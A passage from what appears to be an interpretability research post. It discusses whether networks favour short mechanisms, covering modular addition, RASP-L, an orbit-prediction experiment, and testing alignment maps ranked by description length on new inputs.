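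Length also depends on the language of the description. Modular addition takes one short line in Python, yet networks learn to do it with waves. Waves might be short in a language suited to neural networks, but the argument becomes circular if we choose that language by looking at what networks learn. The work on RASP-L and C-RASP avoids this by choosing a language suited to transformers before testing its predictions. Nobody has an equally good language for most of what large models do. UK AISI lists a related open problem, which is to find a preference for short hypotheses that is practical to compute with and still supports proofs about learning.

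In the orbit experiment, the transformer didn't learn Newton's law of gravity, even though the law is very compact. This may be because the law gives only the force at each moment, and turning forces into a path takes many small steps. Several rough methods of continuing a curve might be easier for a network with a fixed number of layers to compute.

If training favours short mechanisms, we have a reason to trust a causal model with a short alignment map before trying it on new inputs. That would help answer the circularity charge raised earlier. Researchers could check this by fitting many maps with equally good IIA, ranking them by length, and only then testing whether the shorter ones work more often on unfamiliar inputs.
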